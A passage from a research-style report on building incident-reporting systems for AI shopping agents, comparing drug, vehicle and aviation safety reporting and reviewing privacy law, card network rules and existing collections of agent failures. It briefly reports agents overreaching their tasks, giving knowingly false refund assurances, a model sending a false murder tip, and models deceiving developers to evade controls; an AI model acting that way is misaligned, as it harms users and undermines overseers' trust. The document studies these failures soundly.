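Payment records also contain less detail than insurance claims. A claim includes a diagnosis and often the drug or treatment, while a card payment record normally includes only the shop, the date and the amount. A search of payments could show, for example, that people returned 8% of agent purchases and 5% of their own purchases from the same shops, but not that the agents had been buying the wrong size. Still, the comparison would include refunds, which far outnumber disputes in many shops, and it would not depend on anyone blaming the agent.

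### The early-warning rule for vehicles

American drivers can complain about a vehicle to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates road safety. The form asks for the vehicle's make, model and year, the affected part, and a description of what happened. NHTSA publishes the complaints with personal details removed, and its staff use them to decide what to investigate.

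Complaints alone failed to alert the regulator in the 1990s, when the tread was peeling off Firestone tires, many of them on Ford Explorers. In July 1998 Sam Boyden, a researcher at the insurer State Farm, told NHTSA that he had found 21 insurance claims involving the tires. NHTSA did not open an investigation until May 2000, and it eventually linked the tires to 271 deaths. As with Vioxx, someone searching claims data noticed the problem before the regulator did.

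Congress responded with a law in 2000 that led to NHTSA's Early Warning Reporting program. Manufacturers must report claims of deaths and injuries, and larger ones must also send quarterly counts of complaints, warranty claims, property damage claims and reports from dealers and field staff. They break these counts down by model, year and part, and state how many vehicles they made. NHTSA can therefore calculate rates, and the counts include defects that a dealer repaired for free and the owner never reported to the government. An equivalent rule for agents would require providers to report refund requests by agent version, along with the number of purchases.

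The rule works only if companies follow it. In 2014 Honda admitted that it had not reported 1,729 claims of deaths and injuries over 11 years, which it blamed partly on computer programming and data entry errors. It paid a $70 million penalty. For most of that time, NHTSA did not notice the missing claims, although Honda's totals were far lower than those of comparable companies.

### General Motors and Toyota

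General Motors fitted some small cars with a faulty ignition switch. A heavy key ring or a bump could turn the key out of position, shutting off the engine and disabling the airbags. The company recalled about 2.6 million cars in 2014, roughly a decade after engineers learned of problems with the switch. Its compensation fund accepted claims for 124 deaths.

The Transportation Department's inspector general later found that NHTSA had received 9,266 complaints about the affected models between 2003 and 2013. Of these, 72 described an airbag that did not open, and 21 of those mentioned the ignition switch as a possible cause. In 2007 an NHTSA official proposed investigating the airbags, citing 29 complaints, four fatal crashes and 14 reports from the field. A panel rejected the proposal, partly because the cars did not stand out from similar models.

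NHTSA's investigators did not connect the ignition switch to the airbag failures. Owners reported stalling engines, and other people reported airbags that failed in a crash, so the evidence was spread across different parts of the file. General Motors had treated the stalling as an inconvenience, not a safety defect. A Wisconsin state trooper made the connection in a 2007 crash report, but the investigators missed it even though NHTSA had the report in its files. In 2014 the agency was receiving about 330 complaints a day and had one person doing the initial screening.

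Complaints about an agent's fault could be scattered in the same way. If the agent misread product variants, some users might report a wrong size, others an unrecognized charge and others a merchant that refused a return. Comparing one dispute code with the average might show nothing unusual. Current language models can read 330 complaints a day, so the number of screeners should no longer be a serious obstacle. But the models could connect the complaints only if some records described both the wrong size and how the agent had chosen it.

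The problem with the Toyota complaints was close to the opposite. In August 2009, four people died near San Diego when a Toyota-made Lexus accelerated out of control. One of them described it in an emergency call that television stations played repeatedly. Toyota then recalled millions of vehicles because floor mats could trap the accelerator or the pedal could stick, and complaints surged. By February 2010, NHTSA had received allegations of 34 deaths from unintended acceleration in Toyotas since 2000. By late May the total was 89, mostly because people were reporting older crashes.

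Many drivers insisted they had been pressing the brake. NHTSA examined the data recorders from 58 vehicles in which drivers blamed a crash on sudden acceleration, and in 35 of them the recorder showed no braking. Investigators concluded that many drivers had pressed the accelerator by mistake. NASA spent ten months looking for an electronic fault that could explain the reports and did not find one.

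But the mats and sticking pedals were real defects, and in 2014 Toyota agreed to pay $1.2 billion to end a criminal investigation into whether it had misled customers about them. In 2013, an Oklahoma jury also found Toyota liable for a fatal crash after an expert witness criticized its software. NASA had said that not finding a fault didn't prove there was none. The surge in complaints therefore included both real defects and drivers' mistakes, and readers couldn't tell them apart from the text alone because drivers in both cases believed the car was at fault.

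An agent's log could serve the same purpose in a disputed purchase as the data recorder did in these crashes. A user who overlooked "non-refundable" on an approval screen may later be certain that it wasn't there, and only a copy of the screen could show that it was.

### Pilots who report their own mistakes

In December 1974 the crew of a TWA jet approaching Washington's Dulles airport misunderstood an instruction, descended too early and hit a mountain, killing all 92 people aboard. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same kind of instruction and narrowly missed the same mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning did not reach TWA's.

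The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) set up a reporting program the next year. Pilots were reluctant to admit mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so in 1976 NASA took over the reports, and the program became the Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS). Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can use it. The FAA generally waives the penalty for an unintentional violation if the person reported it to NASA within ten days. The waiver does not cover crimes or accidents.

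Analysts at NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) read each report and may phone the person who wrote it. They then remove the name and other identifying details before adding the report to a public database. If a report describes an urgent hazard, such as a confusing runway sign, they alert the FAA or whoever can fix it. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (Bommasani, Singer and colleagues, 2025) uses ASRS as an example of how confidentiality can encourage people to report.

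NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) received about 400 reports a month in its early years and now receives more than 8,000. NASA warns that the database cannot show how common a problem is, because reporting is voluntary and some groups report more than others. The twentyfold increase therefore does not show that flying has become more dangerous. Similarly, ten reports of a confusing sign show only that at least ten people had trouble with it.

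Good reports don't guarantee that anyone will act on them. On 29 January 2025 an airliner and an Army helicopter collided near Washington's Reagan National Airport, killing 67 people. Pilots had previously reported close encounters with helicopters there to ASRS. After the crash, investigators found 15,214 times between October 2021 and December 2024 when an airliner and a helicopter came within about a nautical mile of each other and less than 400 feet apart in altitude. In 85 of these cases, they were less than 1,500 feet apart horizontally and less than 200 feet apart vertically. The FAA had much of this information before the crash but had not recognized the danger.

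It isn't clear who would fill the pilot's role in a reporting system for AI agents. The user usually did nothing wrong, and software has no license that could be suspended. The nearest equivalents are probably the engineers and support staff at the agent's provider, who may see an error long before outsiders do but might fear the consequences of reporting it. ASRS protects individuals who made mistakes. Giving a provider the same protection would be harder to justify, because the provider might use a prompt report to avoid compensating its customers.

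### What the better systems had in common

In *Known Unknowns and Unknown Unknowns* (2025), Gailmard, Spence and colleagues at Stanford compared 11 reporting systems, including FAERS, VAERS, ASRS and the early-warning rule, to decide how one for AI should work. They also reviewed 21 earlier studies of such systems. They recommend defining narrowly what people must report, revising the rules regularly, legally protecting those who report honestly, combining compulsory and voluntary reporting, and giving other agencies and researchers access to the data.

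These cases give good support for the narrow definition. Reviewers could confirm anaphylaxis and intussusception because doctors agree on what these are. "Unintended acceleration" covered both trapped pedals and drivers' mistakes. For agents, "the order broke a written instruction" is much closer to the medical categories than "the agent did something I didn't want" is.

The other features are less decisive. VAERS is public, but so were the complaints about General Motors. The early-warning rule is compulsory, but Honda broke it for 11 years. In the RotaShield, myocarditis and dabigatran cases, investigators tested the suspicions raised by the reports against other data that included people who hadn't reported anything. NHTSA likewise used recorders from the cars to resolve many of the Toyota complaints. One of the 11 systems that Gailmard and colleagues compared, the Vaccine Safety Datalink,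 mainly searches medical records, so it doesn't depend on anyone filing a report.

Somebody also needs the time and authority to follow up on reports. The CDC recommended a pause within weeks of noticing the RotaShield reports, while the FAA left the helicopter route in place despite years of near misses. Outsiders can help investigate. Gailmard and colleagues describe RADAR, a project in which academic researchers investigated suspected drug reactions and sometimes identified them faster than the FDA did.

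They advise making AI reporting compulsory at first only for severe events, such as security breaches and failures that threaten safety, and voluntary for lesser harms. This would keep a new agency from receiving more reports than it could handle, but cases like the wrong water filter and the non-refundable ticket would be reported only voluntarily, and voluntary reporting is where medicine has had its worst gaps. As a compromise based on the early-warning rule, providers could file full reports on severe cases and quarterly counts of minor ones.

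### Where the comparison with agents fails

A dose of RotaShield given in June 1999 was essentially the same product as one given the previous October, so investigators could combine nine months of reports. But an agent's provider may change the model, its instructions or its shopping tools every week. Suppose an agent makes 100,000 purchases a week and, as in the invented example, 20 of them lead to disputes over misbehavior. In its mortgage trial, Dai and colleagues' test needed at least 403 reports on average to raise an alarm, which would take about 20 weeks at that rate. The version that caused the first disputes would have been replaced long before then. Some users wouldn't file until close to the 120-day limit, about 17 weekly updates after the purchase.

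Drug companies and regulators have rarely needed to act that quickly. When they withdrew a drug because of side effects, the median time from the first reported reaction to the first withdrawal was six years.

Investigators could combine reports across versions if they thought the same fault had persisted, but they might then blame a new version for errors the provider had already fixed. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026), in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*, suggest estimating trends in harm and in use separately, then comparing them. A bias that stays the same from year to year largely cancels out. They do not classify a trend when experts' plausible range for harm or use spans more than a factor of 100.

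But reporting bias can change suddenly, as it did with Toyota. Mengesha and colleagues use the example of conversations in which a chatbot encouraged, or failed to discourage, suicidal thoughts or self-harm. Matching entries in the AI Incident Database covered two cases in 2024 and between 10,014 and 110,025 in 2025. Most of that increase appears to come from a few entries that each summarize many cases, including one based on a statement by OpenAI about its users. The team rightly uses these counts only as a minimum.

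The second difference is that one model can power many products. A shopping app, a travel site and a bank's assistant may all use the same model, each with its own name and instructions. If the model tends to ignore refund conditions, each company may see only a handful of complaints and treat them as its own problem. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (2025) notes that harms from such models can take many forms, occur in many settings and affect different people, which makes the common cause harder to recognize.

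The car industry has had this problem with parts that several manufacturers share. Takata supplied airbags to 19 vehicle manufacturers, and some of its inflators could explode and spray metal fragments at the driver. One ruptured in a Honda in 2004, but the first recall came only in 2008 and covered about 4,000 cars. The recalls eventually reached about 67 million airbags in the United States. Vehicle records at least made it possible to trace which cars contained the part, whereas a card statement doesn't show which model an agent runs on, and the shop may not know.

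Gailmard and colleagues recommend sending reports of AI incidents through existing agencies where possible, so that a medical failure goes to the FDA and an aviation failure to ASRS. If several industries use the same model, this could scatter the reports about it even further. Gailmard and colleagues suggest that a central office or a joint team could connect the reports, but this would work only if each report identified the model and its version as well as the product.

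The same fault may also depend on the product. In Wang and colleagues' collection of agent failures, the way a company deployed a model appeared to affect how it failed. A travel site might trigger the error with a badly worded instruction that the shopping app does not use. Investigators would need to compare products that share a model, and also products that share a design, much as they might compare cars that have the same airbag but different wiring.

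An AI agent's failure can be easier to reproduce than a drug reaction or a car crash. A doctor usually can't ethically give a patient a suspect drug again to see whether the reaction returns, and an engineer can't repeat a fatal crash. But an agent's provider can rerun a purchase if it has kept the old version of the agent and the purchase records. A single well-documented complaint could then show that a fault is real, though not how many customers it has affected.

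## Who holds the records, and who may see them?

An investigator needs the user's instruction, the pages the agent read, the order and the complaint to rerun a disputed purchase, but usually no single company has all of these. Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance*, find the same problem with AI failures in general. Model developers, cloud providers and the companies that build products on the models each see only some of the signs of harm.

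| Holder | What it has | What it usually lacks |
|---|---|---|
| Issuer | The cardholder's complaint and her earlier disputes | The instruction to the agent and the details of the order |
| Card network | The dispute code and any documents the banks exchanged | The conversation, and complaints the bank settled by itself |
| Merchant | The order, the product page, and delivery and return records | The instruction, and often the fact that an agent placed the order |
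| Wallet | The basket and the user's approval | Anything that happened after the payment |
| Agent's provider | The conversation, the agent's logs and the model version | The outcome, unless the user reports it |

In the water filter case, the provider has the refrigerator model and the merchant has the part number, but the bank that judges the claim has neither. TinyFish's *Market Pulse* points out that a dispute also doesn't show why the agent chose one option over another. Only the provider's logs could show that, but Sidhu and colleagues warn that agents' memory systems may not keep enough information to trace what happened.

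### Who could join the records

The user is in the best position to collect the evidence. She can copy the conversation, save the order confirmation and download her card statement. But she is unlikely to do this for a small purchase, such as a cheap filter, and she can't see the agent's internal logs.

Some companies hold more than one of these records. OpenAI runs the agent and ChatGPT Wallet, so it has the conversation and the approved basket. American Express issues cards and runs its own network, so it has the complaint and the chargeback code. If a user pays with an American Express card through ChatGPT Wallet, those two companies could probably settle most cases between them. A Visa card from an ordinary bank raises the number of companies to three, because the bank and Visa are separate, and a separate wallet would add a fourth.

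Companies already share records when it saves them money. Visa's Order Insight passes merchants' order details to banks, and Visa is piloting a Dispute Resolution Network that lets merchants settle complaints before they escalate. A researcher could build on these systems, although neither appears to include the user's conversation with the agent.

Joining the files also requires a shared identifier. An order number would work if the wallet, the merchant and the bank all kept it. A card number would work less well because wallets replace it with tokens.

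### What US law lets a bank share

The main US financial privacy law, the Gramm-Leach-Bliley Act, restricts a joined dataset but doesn't block it. The detailed rule, in eCFR's *Privacy of Consumer Financial Information (Regulation P)* (2011), protects card purchase information. A bank can give it to an outside company only after telling customers about this kind of sharing and giving them a reasonable chance to refuse, such as 30 days. If a customer doesn't respond, the bank can share the information.

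A bank could lawfully give researchers the dispute files of every customer who had not opted out. If its existing privacy notice didn't cover such recipients, the bank would first have to send a new one. Few banks would want to write to millions of customers about research into shopping errors. The customers who opted out might also differ from the rest.

The opt-out rule has exceptions, but none for research. A bank can skip the opt-out step when it needs to share data to process a purchase, according to the CFPB's *Exceptions to notice and opt out requirements for processing and servicing transactions*. The CFPB's *Other exceptions to notice and opt out requirements* adds cases such as sharing data to prevent fraud, to resolve a customer's dispute, to answer a regulator, or with the customer's consent.

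The dispute exception might let a bank ask an agent's provider what the filter's buyer had requested. Together, the bank's and the provider's information would form the record a researcher needs. But a company that receives bank data under the processing or dispute exceptions can generally use it only for the activity that justified the sharing. Using the data for research would require consent or a new notice.

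Merchants have more freedom under this law because accepting cards doesn't make a shop a financial institution. State privacy laws and the shop's own promises to customers govern its order records. The federal rule also excludes "blind data", which is records without identifiers such as names, addresses and account numbers. A bank could remove those details and share the purchase records without asking anyone, although people might still be recognizable from them.

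### What the card networks' rules allow

The card networks' confidentiality rules would stop a network from giving a researcher identifiable dispute files on its own initiative, but they allow it to share statistics. Mastercard (2026) lists 14 permitted uses of confidential data, including resolving chargebacks, answering government requests, and any purpose the individual has consented to. Mastercard can also publish aggregated reports, as long as they don't identify a cardholder or any bank other than the one that ordered the report.

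Mastercard could therefore publish the number of disputes over agent purchases by month and dispute code, but not by bank. The rule does not clearly prevent it from naming agents. That could change if an agent's provider joined the network as a customer, because the rule protects Mastercard's "customers", which include some digital payment companies as well as banks.

Visa (2024) makes similar promises to its member banks. It can release aggregated data that doesn't reveal any single bank's figures, or disclose a bank's data with that bank's consent. For US cardholders' information, the cardholder's consent is enough. Both networks' rules therefore allow a study of volunteers. Visa's rules also permit other disclosures that comply with the law, so Visa has more discretion than Mastercard has under its list.

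A Visa member bank can use the network's confidential information only to run its card program, unless Visa agrees in writing to another use. To publish a study of its disputes, the bank would have to separate what its customers told it from what it learned through Visa's systems.

### The card security standard

The Payment Card Industry Data Security Standard makes a joined dataset more expensive but does not prohibit it. Anyone who stores, processes or transmits card account data must make stored card numbers unreadable, restrict access to them, and never keep the three- or four-digit security code after a payment has gone through.

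A researcher can avoid most of this by never collecting full card numbers. An order number is enough to match a complaint to a purchase, and the card's last four digits can help resolve doubtful matches. Free text is a greater problem because people sometimes type their full card numbers into a chat or complaint. Someone would have to scan for them before the text left the company.

### European data protection law

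The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts a joined dataset and makes it expensive, but it allows more research than many companies assume. Under its principle of purpose limitation, a company that collected data to complete a purchase can't simply reuse it for an incompatible purpose. Scientific research counts as compatible if the researchers take safeguards, such as using no more data than they need and replacing names with codes.

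The research exemption doesn't remove the need for a legal basis. A university might rely on its public task, and a company might argue that its legitimate interest in finding faults outweighs the intrusion on users. Consent is another option, but users can withdraw it. Researchers need a stronger justification to use records of purchases that reveal a person's health, religion or politics. A collection of wrong orders would include many for medicines, and those errors might matter most.

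Replacing names with codes doesn't normally take data outside the GDPR, since someone with the key can reverse it. In September 2025, in a case between the European Data Protection Supervisor and the Single Resolution Board, the EU's highest court ruled that coded data might not count as personal data for a recipient who has no reasonable means of identifying anyone. This could help a researcher who receives only coded files, but it helps less if the researcher has to join them with a merchant's orders, because each new source makes people easier to identify.

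### Providers' privacy terms

A provider's privacy terms can block outside access, but the provider can change them. OpenAI's and Anthropic's policies let the companies study conversations to improve their services, and let them use or share information that no longer identifies anyone. The policies don't give outside researchers a right to any data. If a travel site builds its agent on another company's model, the site may control the conversations, and the model's developer would then need the site's agreement to release them.

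Deletion may be a bigger obstacle than secrecy. OpenAI and Anthropic both normally erase a conversation from their systems within 30 days after the user deletes it. A cardholder generally has 120 days to dispute a purchase, so the user's instruction to the agent could be gone before the bank hears about the error. US banks must keep, for two years, evidence that they followed the rules on card disputes, so a record of the complaint will often remain after the evidence needed to judge it has been deleted.

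### Why removing names is not enough

Purchases can identify people even without names. In *Unique in the Shopping Mall* (2015), de Montjoye, Radaelli and colleagues studied three months of card records from 1.1 million people in an unnamed wealthy country. The records covered 10,000 shops and contained no names or account numbers. The team picked people at random, took a few of each person's purchases, and checked whether anyone else in the data had been in the same shops on the same days.

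Four purchases were enough to single out 90% of people. Knowing roughly how much a person had paid raised the risk of identification by 22% on average. Someone who had seen a colleague in a café, a bakery, a shoe shop and a restaurant could probably find that colleague's record and read the rest of it.

Making the data less precise made people harder to identify, but did not prevent it. The team merged the shops into groups of 350, replaced exact days with 15-day periods and kept only approximate prices. Four purchases then identified fewer than 15% of people, but ten still identified more than 80%.

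Sánchez, Martínez and Domingo-Ferrer objected in a 2016 comment that the team had tested weak anonymization methods when better ones were available. They also argued that a person who is unique in a sample may not be unique in the whole population, so an attacker could pick the wrong person. These are fair points about how often identification would succeed. But the better methods make records more alike, and an investigator of agent errors needs the details that distinguish one purchase from another.

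The result doesn't apply directly to disputes. De Montjoye and colleagues had three months of each person's purchases, while a dispute file may contain only one purchase per person. If researchers removed any code linking one cardholder's disputes, outsiders would find it harder to identify her. The merchant could still identify her by looking up the date, product and price in its own orders.

A user's instruction to an agent may reveal more than the payment record does. In 2006 the internet company AOL published about 20 million searches by 650,000 users, with names replaced by numbers. Reporters at The New York Times soon identified user 4417749 from her searches as Thelma Arnold, a widow in Georgia. People tell agents at least as much as they tell search engines. An instruction to send a walking frame to the user's mother before her operation next Tuesday could identify both the user and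 the mother to anyone who knew them.

### Publishing complaints with the identifying details removed

The CFPB has the most relevant experience in publishing consumers' own words. Before publishing a description, it uses software and human reviewers to remove names, account numbers and similar details. It replaces most of each date with Xs. For consumers who agree to publication, it gives only the first three digits of the ZIP code, or none if the ZIP code has fewer than 20,000 people.

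This leaves the story readable but removes details needed to investigate it. Nobody can match the complaint to the merchant's file without an order number, and it is hard to tell which version of an agent was running if the purchase date is missing. The record includes the date of the complaint, but that may be months after the purchase. The consent requirement also leaves out people who would rather not have their complaints published online, even anonymously.

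A reviewer could replace the purchase date with the agent's version number. This would keep the fact that matters for research and reveal much less about the user, as long as many people had used that version.

### Counts and added noise

Publishing only totals protects people better, and many agencies also withhold small totals. The US Medicare program generally doesn't allow publication of any number from 1 to 10. Under that rule, a card network could report that 240 people had disputed an agent's grocery orders, but not that four of them had received food containing an ingredient they had told the agent to avoid. The rule would hide rare errors first, even serious ones. The network would sometimes have to hide a larger number too, so that nobody could work out the missing one by subtraction.

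Differential privacy, which Dwork, McSherry, Nissim and Smith introduced in 2006, gives a mathematical guarantee by adding random noise to the results. Suppose D and D′ are two datasets that differ only in one person's data. A method M is ε-differentially private if, for every set S of possible results,

Pr[M(D) ∈ S] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(D′) ∈ S].

The published result is then almost equally likely whether or not any given person filed a dispute. A smaller ε means more privacy and more noise. If each person can raise a count by at most one, the publisher can add noise from a Laplace distribution with scale 1/ε, which has a standard deviation of about 1.4/ε.

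With ε set to 1, a true count of 200 disputes would usually come out between 197 and 203, which is accurate enough for most purposes. But each further table about the same people uses up some of the privacy guarantee. If a network published 100 overlapping tables and kept the total ε at 1, each table would get an ε of 0.01 and noise with a standard deviation of about 141, which would make a count of 200 almost useless. The network would therefore have to decide early which questions mattered, before anyone knew to ask about new kinds of agent failure.

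### Secure rooms and automated summaries

A secure facility lets researchers work with nearly all of the detail. The US Census Bureau runs research centers where approved researchers analyze confidential records on controlled computers, and staff check the results before releasing them. A similar center could hold instructions, orders and complaints side by side, but outsiders could not read the cases or check the labels. Approval can also take months, by which time the provider may have replaced the agent several times.

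The companies could instead keep their own files and return only totals, as insurers do for the FDA's Sentinel system. This works less well for agent errors. An insurer can usually see both the prescription and the hospital stay, but the evidence for one agent purchase is split among several companies. Neither the merchant nor the provider could identify a wrong filter without the other's record, so they would first have to match their files in some protected way.

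Anthropic has tried another approach with its own users' conversations. *Clio* (Tamkin, McCain et al., 2024) describes a system in which Claude summarizes each conversation, leaving out private details. The system groups similar summaries, discards groups that come from too few people, and has Claude describe each remaining group. A final automated check removes descriptions that seem too revealing. Human analysts see the groups instead of the conversations.

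Anthropic tested Clio on artificial conversations with known topics, and it recovered the mix of topics with 94% accuracy. Anthropic also used it to find coordinated misuse that was hard to spot in any single conversation. A provider could use the same method to count users who returned to complain that an agent had bought the wrong size, including those who never went to their bank.

Clio's summaries cannot be linked to individual purchases. An analyst might learn that several hundred people had complained about non-refundable tickets, but not whether the tickets were non-refundable, because Clio analyzes only the conversation. It would also miss users who believed an agent's false assurance. The minimum group size hides rare failures, much as it does in published counts. The provider also decides which questions to ask and whether to publish the answers.

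### Why companies keep the files closed

A provider's file of its agent's confirmed errors would be useful to anyone who wanted to sue the provider, and a court could order the provider to hand it over. In November 2025 a US magistrate judge ordered OpenAI to give 20 million de-identified ChatGPT conversations to news publishers suing it over copyright, and a district judge upheld the order in January 2026. Those conversations were an unsorted sample. A file in which the provider had already labeled each case as its agent's fault would be much more useful to a lawyer for dissatisfied shoppers.

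Companies also keep their records private because they worry about regulators and competitors. A bank's files might show that it wrongly refused customers' claims, and competitors might learn from a merchant's files how many of its products people return. The first provider to publish its error counts would probably look worse than those that published nothing, even if its agent was the best. Pilots report more freely when the law protects them from punishment, but similar protection for a provider could make it harder for customers to recover their money.

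Companies do have some reasons to share records. Some banks have asked for better records of agent purchases, and providers need complaints to find faults that their software misses. Sidhu and colleagues cite a study of cloud services for generative AI in which people rather than automated monitors reported 38.3% of incidents. These are much stronger reasons to pass records between companies than to publish them. A provider can use its customers' complaints to fix an agent without disclosing how many it received.

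### Would a wrong purchase count as an AI incident?

Laws on reporting AI incidents would do little to make these files accessible. The EU's AI Act requires companies to report "serious incidents". Sidhu and colleagues list these as death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights, and serious harm to property or the environment. A company has two days to report an infrastructure disruption, ten to report a death and 15 for most other cases.

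The duty covers "high-risk" systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring, and the most capable general-purpose models. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing the high-risk rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027, but the delay would make little difference to shopping agents because ordinary shopping is not on the high-risk list. The duty on general-purpose models is more relevant because a leading agent may run on one, but it applies to the model's provider, not to a shop or travel site that uses the model.

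An agent's purchase of a useless filter or a non-refundable ticket would not meet the EU's definition of a serious incident, but ignoring a user's allergy and putting her in the hospital might. Sending her medical history to a merchant in breach of data protection law might also qualify, since the EU treats data protection as a fundamental right. Even then, the public might never see the report. Mengesha and colleagues point out that reports about high-risk systems go to national authorities and those about general-purpose models go to the EU's AI Office, and nobody has to combine or publish them.

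California's law, SB 53, took effect in January 2026 and is narrower. It applies to developers that train models with more than 10^26 computing operations. They must report a "critical safety incident" to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or alert an appropriate authority within 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury. Sidhu and colleagues list four kinds of incident:

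- theft of, or tampering with, a model's internal parameters that leads to death or injury
- harm from a catastrophic risk, which the law ties to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries or over $1 billion in damage
- loss of control of a model that causes death or injury
- a model deceiving its own developer to evade controls, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that materially increases catastrophic risk

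Only the last item covers deception, and it applies only when the developer is the one deceived. An agent falsely telling its user that a ticket is refundable would not qualify. The false murder tip that Claude sent to the Philadelphia police probably would not have qualified either, since it injured nobody and did not evade Anthropic's controls.

Small losses don't easily add up to a reportable incident. Even an extra $2 from each of 12.3 million people would fall far short of California's $1 billion threshold. Sidhu and colleagues say it is unresolved whether the same failure across many users should count as one incident or many. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in 2027, adopts California's definition, so it has the same gap. According to Mengesha and colleagues, no other jurisdiction required companies to report AI incidents as of May 2026.

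### The case for wider reporting

California Governor Gavin Newsom commissioned a report on frontier AI in September 2024, and Bommasani and colleagues published it in June 2025. They argue that even perfect safety rules can't prevent every substantial harm, so governments need a way to learn what happens after a model is in use. They expect reports of harm to help existing regulators use their current powers, and to show where no regulator has the power to act.

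That argument fits shopping agents well. The US already has agencies for unfair business practices, bank errors and dangerous products, and they could act on many agent failures without a new AI law. But they lack reports that name the agent and connect the instruction to the purchase. Such reports could also show how often the gap in debit card protection leaves users to pay for an agent's mistake.

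Bommasani and colleagues also advise lawmakers to base reporting thresholds on what they want to achieve, and to revise them as the technology changes. Thresholds can depend on the computing power used to train a model or on the model's effects, such as how many people use it. California chose computing power and catastrophic harm, which suits a law about disasters. A threshold based on the number of purchases an agent makes would be better for finding common errors that affect consumers, because it would cover a small company whose agent places millions of orders using somebody else's model.

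Regulators could obtain some of the records without waiting for such a rule. The FTC can order companies to answer detailed questions even when it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. In September 2025 it used this power to ask seven companies, including OpenAI and Meta, how they test and monitor companion chatbots. It could use a similar order to request data on purchases, refunds and complaints by agent version. The bank privacy rule and the Mastercard rules both allow disclosure to regulators. The FTC normally publishes only combined findings from such inquiries, so outside researchers would see its conclusions but not the individual cases.

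## How could a usable labeled collection be built, and what happens if agents are trained on it?

To learn how agents fail, researchers need individual cases with reliable labels, not just the totals that a regulator's order could produce. Several groups have proposed or tried to collect such cases from reports other than disputes.

### Two proposals for collecting reports

Dai and colleagues propose a scheme they call aggregated individual reporting. People who deal with a particular AI system report specific experiences that they think were harmful. An administrator combines the reports over time to describe how the system behaves, and acts if they reveal a serious pattern, for example by withdrawing a version. Dai and colleagues know of no public scheme like this in mainstream use for AI.

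The CFPB passes each complaint to the company concerned and focuses on getting a response, while VAERS staff look for vaccines with unusually many reports of the same side effect. Much like the CFPB, banks handle cases one at a time, deciding each dispute and then closing the file.

People may not bother to report to the scheme. Disputes could help with this because cardholders already have a reason to file: they want their money back. A dispute also comes with a date, a sum and sometimes the merchant's reply. But the scheme needs every report to identify the AI system, and a dispute normally identifies only the merchant.

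The administrator can be the company that runs the system, an organization that uses it, or an outsider such as a government agency or nonprofit. An agent's provider could check complaints against its logs and fix the fault, but it could also ignore or hide the findings. A travel site that builds its agent on another company's model could change how it uses the model and press the developer for a correction. An outsider would know little beyond what the reports contain, though it could use publicity or legal pressure. Dai and colleagues cite FairFare, which collects pay data from rideshare drivers. Its statistics helped drivers organize and influenced legislation. Other outside projects have closed, often because they depended on grants.

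In 2025, Longpre and colleagues proposed a scheme for disclosing flaws in AI systems. According to Dai and colleagues, it includes a worksheet for people reporting a flaw and a sample procedure for handling reports. Flaw disclosure, such as when a company pays outsiders for finding bugs, usually aims to fix each reported problem rather than combine reports to describe a system's overall behavior. Disputes could reveal flaws that nobody was looking for, with evidence that each one cost somebody money, but they lack what an engineer needs to reproduce a flaw, such as the user's instruction and the agent's version. A bank could ask for some of this by adding a short worksheet to its dispute form.

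### What doctors reported about an AI scribe

An AI scribe listens to a medical appointment and drafts the doctor's notes. In *Patient Safety Risks from AI Scribes*, Dai, Huang and colleagues (2025) studied comments that doctors in a large US hospital system wrote about a scribe from the company Abridge. The data covered 50,123 appointments with 470 doctors between June 2024 and October 2025. Only 55 of the doctors left comments, 467 in total, which is fewer than one per 100 appointments.

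The team used software to group similar comments, removed 77 that did not concern safety, and grouped the rest again. The largest group contained 72 comments about wrong drug names, doses or instructions. Another 67 comments concerned sleep medicine, apparently because one sleep specialist commented very often. Someone who only counted comments might have concluded that the scribe was unusually bad at sleep medicine. When the team kept at most 10 comments per doctor, a group about sleep medicine still appeared.

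The busiest commenter left 151 of the 467 comments. A collection of disputes should therefore give each user a code, so that researchers can tell whether 151 complaints came from one person or from 151 people. The administrator could keep the codes private, since linking a person's purchases makes that person easier to identify.

The study treats the comments as signs that problems exist, not as a measure of how common they are. A doctor can correct a wrong dose in the notes without telling anyone, much as a shopper can return a filter without blaming the agent.

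*End-to-End Evaluation and Governance of an EHR-Embedded AI Agent for Clinicians* (2026) describes how the makers of another scribe, Hyperscribe, linked more than 100 comments to internal investigations and sorted the results into six categories. One covers cases in which the software worked as designed but the clinician had expected something else. Another covers complex faults that need more research, such as an unexplained mixing of different patients' data. Dispute reviewers would need similar categories, or they would have to blame either the agent or the user in every case.

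### Existing collections of agent failures

The closest thing to a public collection of complaints about agents is Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad*. It contains 3,607 reports from public posts on sites including the programming site GitHub and the forum Hacker News, so most probably concern coding agents. It describes its entries as reports, not verified events.

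An AI model labeled these reports and could give one report several labels. It put 1,566 under "overeagerness" and 1,555 under "other misalignment". "Other misalignment" is a catch-all label and applied to 43% of reports, so the other categories probably miss much of what users complain about. The model rated the harm as negligible in 41% of cases and severe in 3%.

METR's *Documented AI Agent Incidents* is much smaller, with 44 cases, but it grades each case separately for overreach and deception. Overreach is how far the agent knowingly went beyond its task, and deception is what it did to hide this. Buying the unrequested eggs would count as overreach, and giving a knowingly false assurance about a refund would count as deception. METR found elements of both in 25 cases. It warns that companies may have missed or withheld much more severe incidents.

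### A proposed design

The following design combines features of these projects with the methods that medical regulators use. It is a proposal that nobody has tested.

The collection should begin with a precise question. Mengesha and colleagues recommend stating who or what is at risk, what exposes them to harm, which harmful event to count, and over what period. For shopping agents, the question could be "Of the purchases agents made after users gave a checkable instruction, how many broke that instruction each month?" This would cover purchases where the user asked for a refundable ticket, but not those where the user asked only for "a good hotel".

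Each record would have six main fields. The table shows their values for the user whose agent bought a non-refundable ticket and called it refundable, assuming she found out when she had to cancel.

| Field | Contents for this ticket |
|---|---|
| Instruction | Her request for a refundable ticket under $300, copied from the chat |
| Permission | A signed limit of $300 for one airline ticket, and a copy of the approval screen, which showed the flight and price but no fare conditions |
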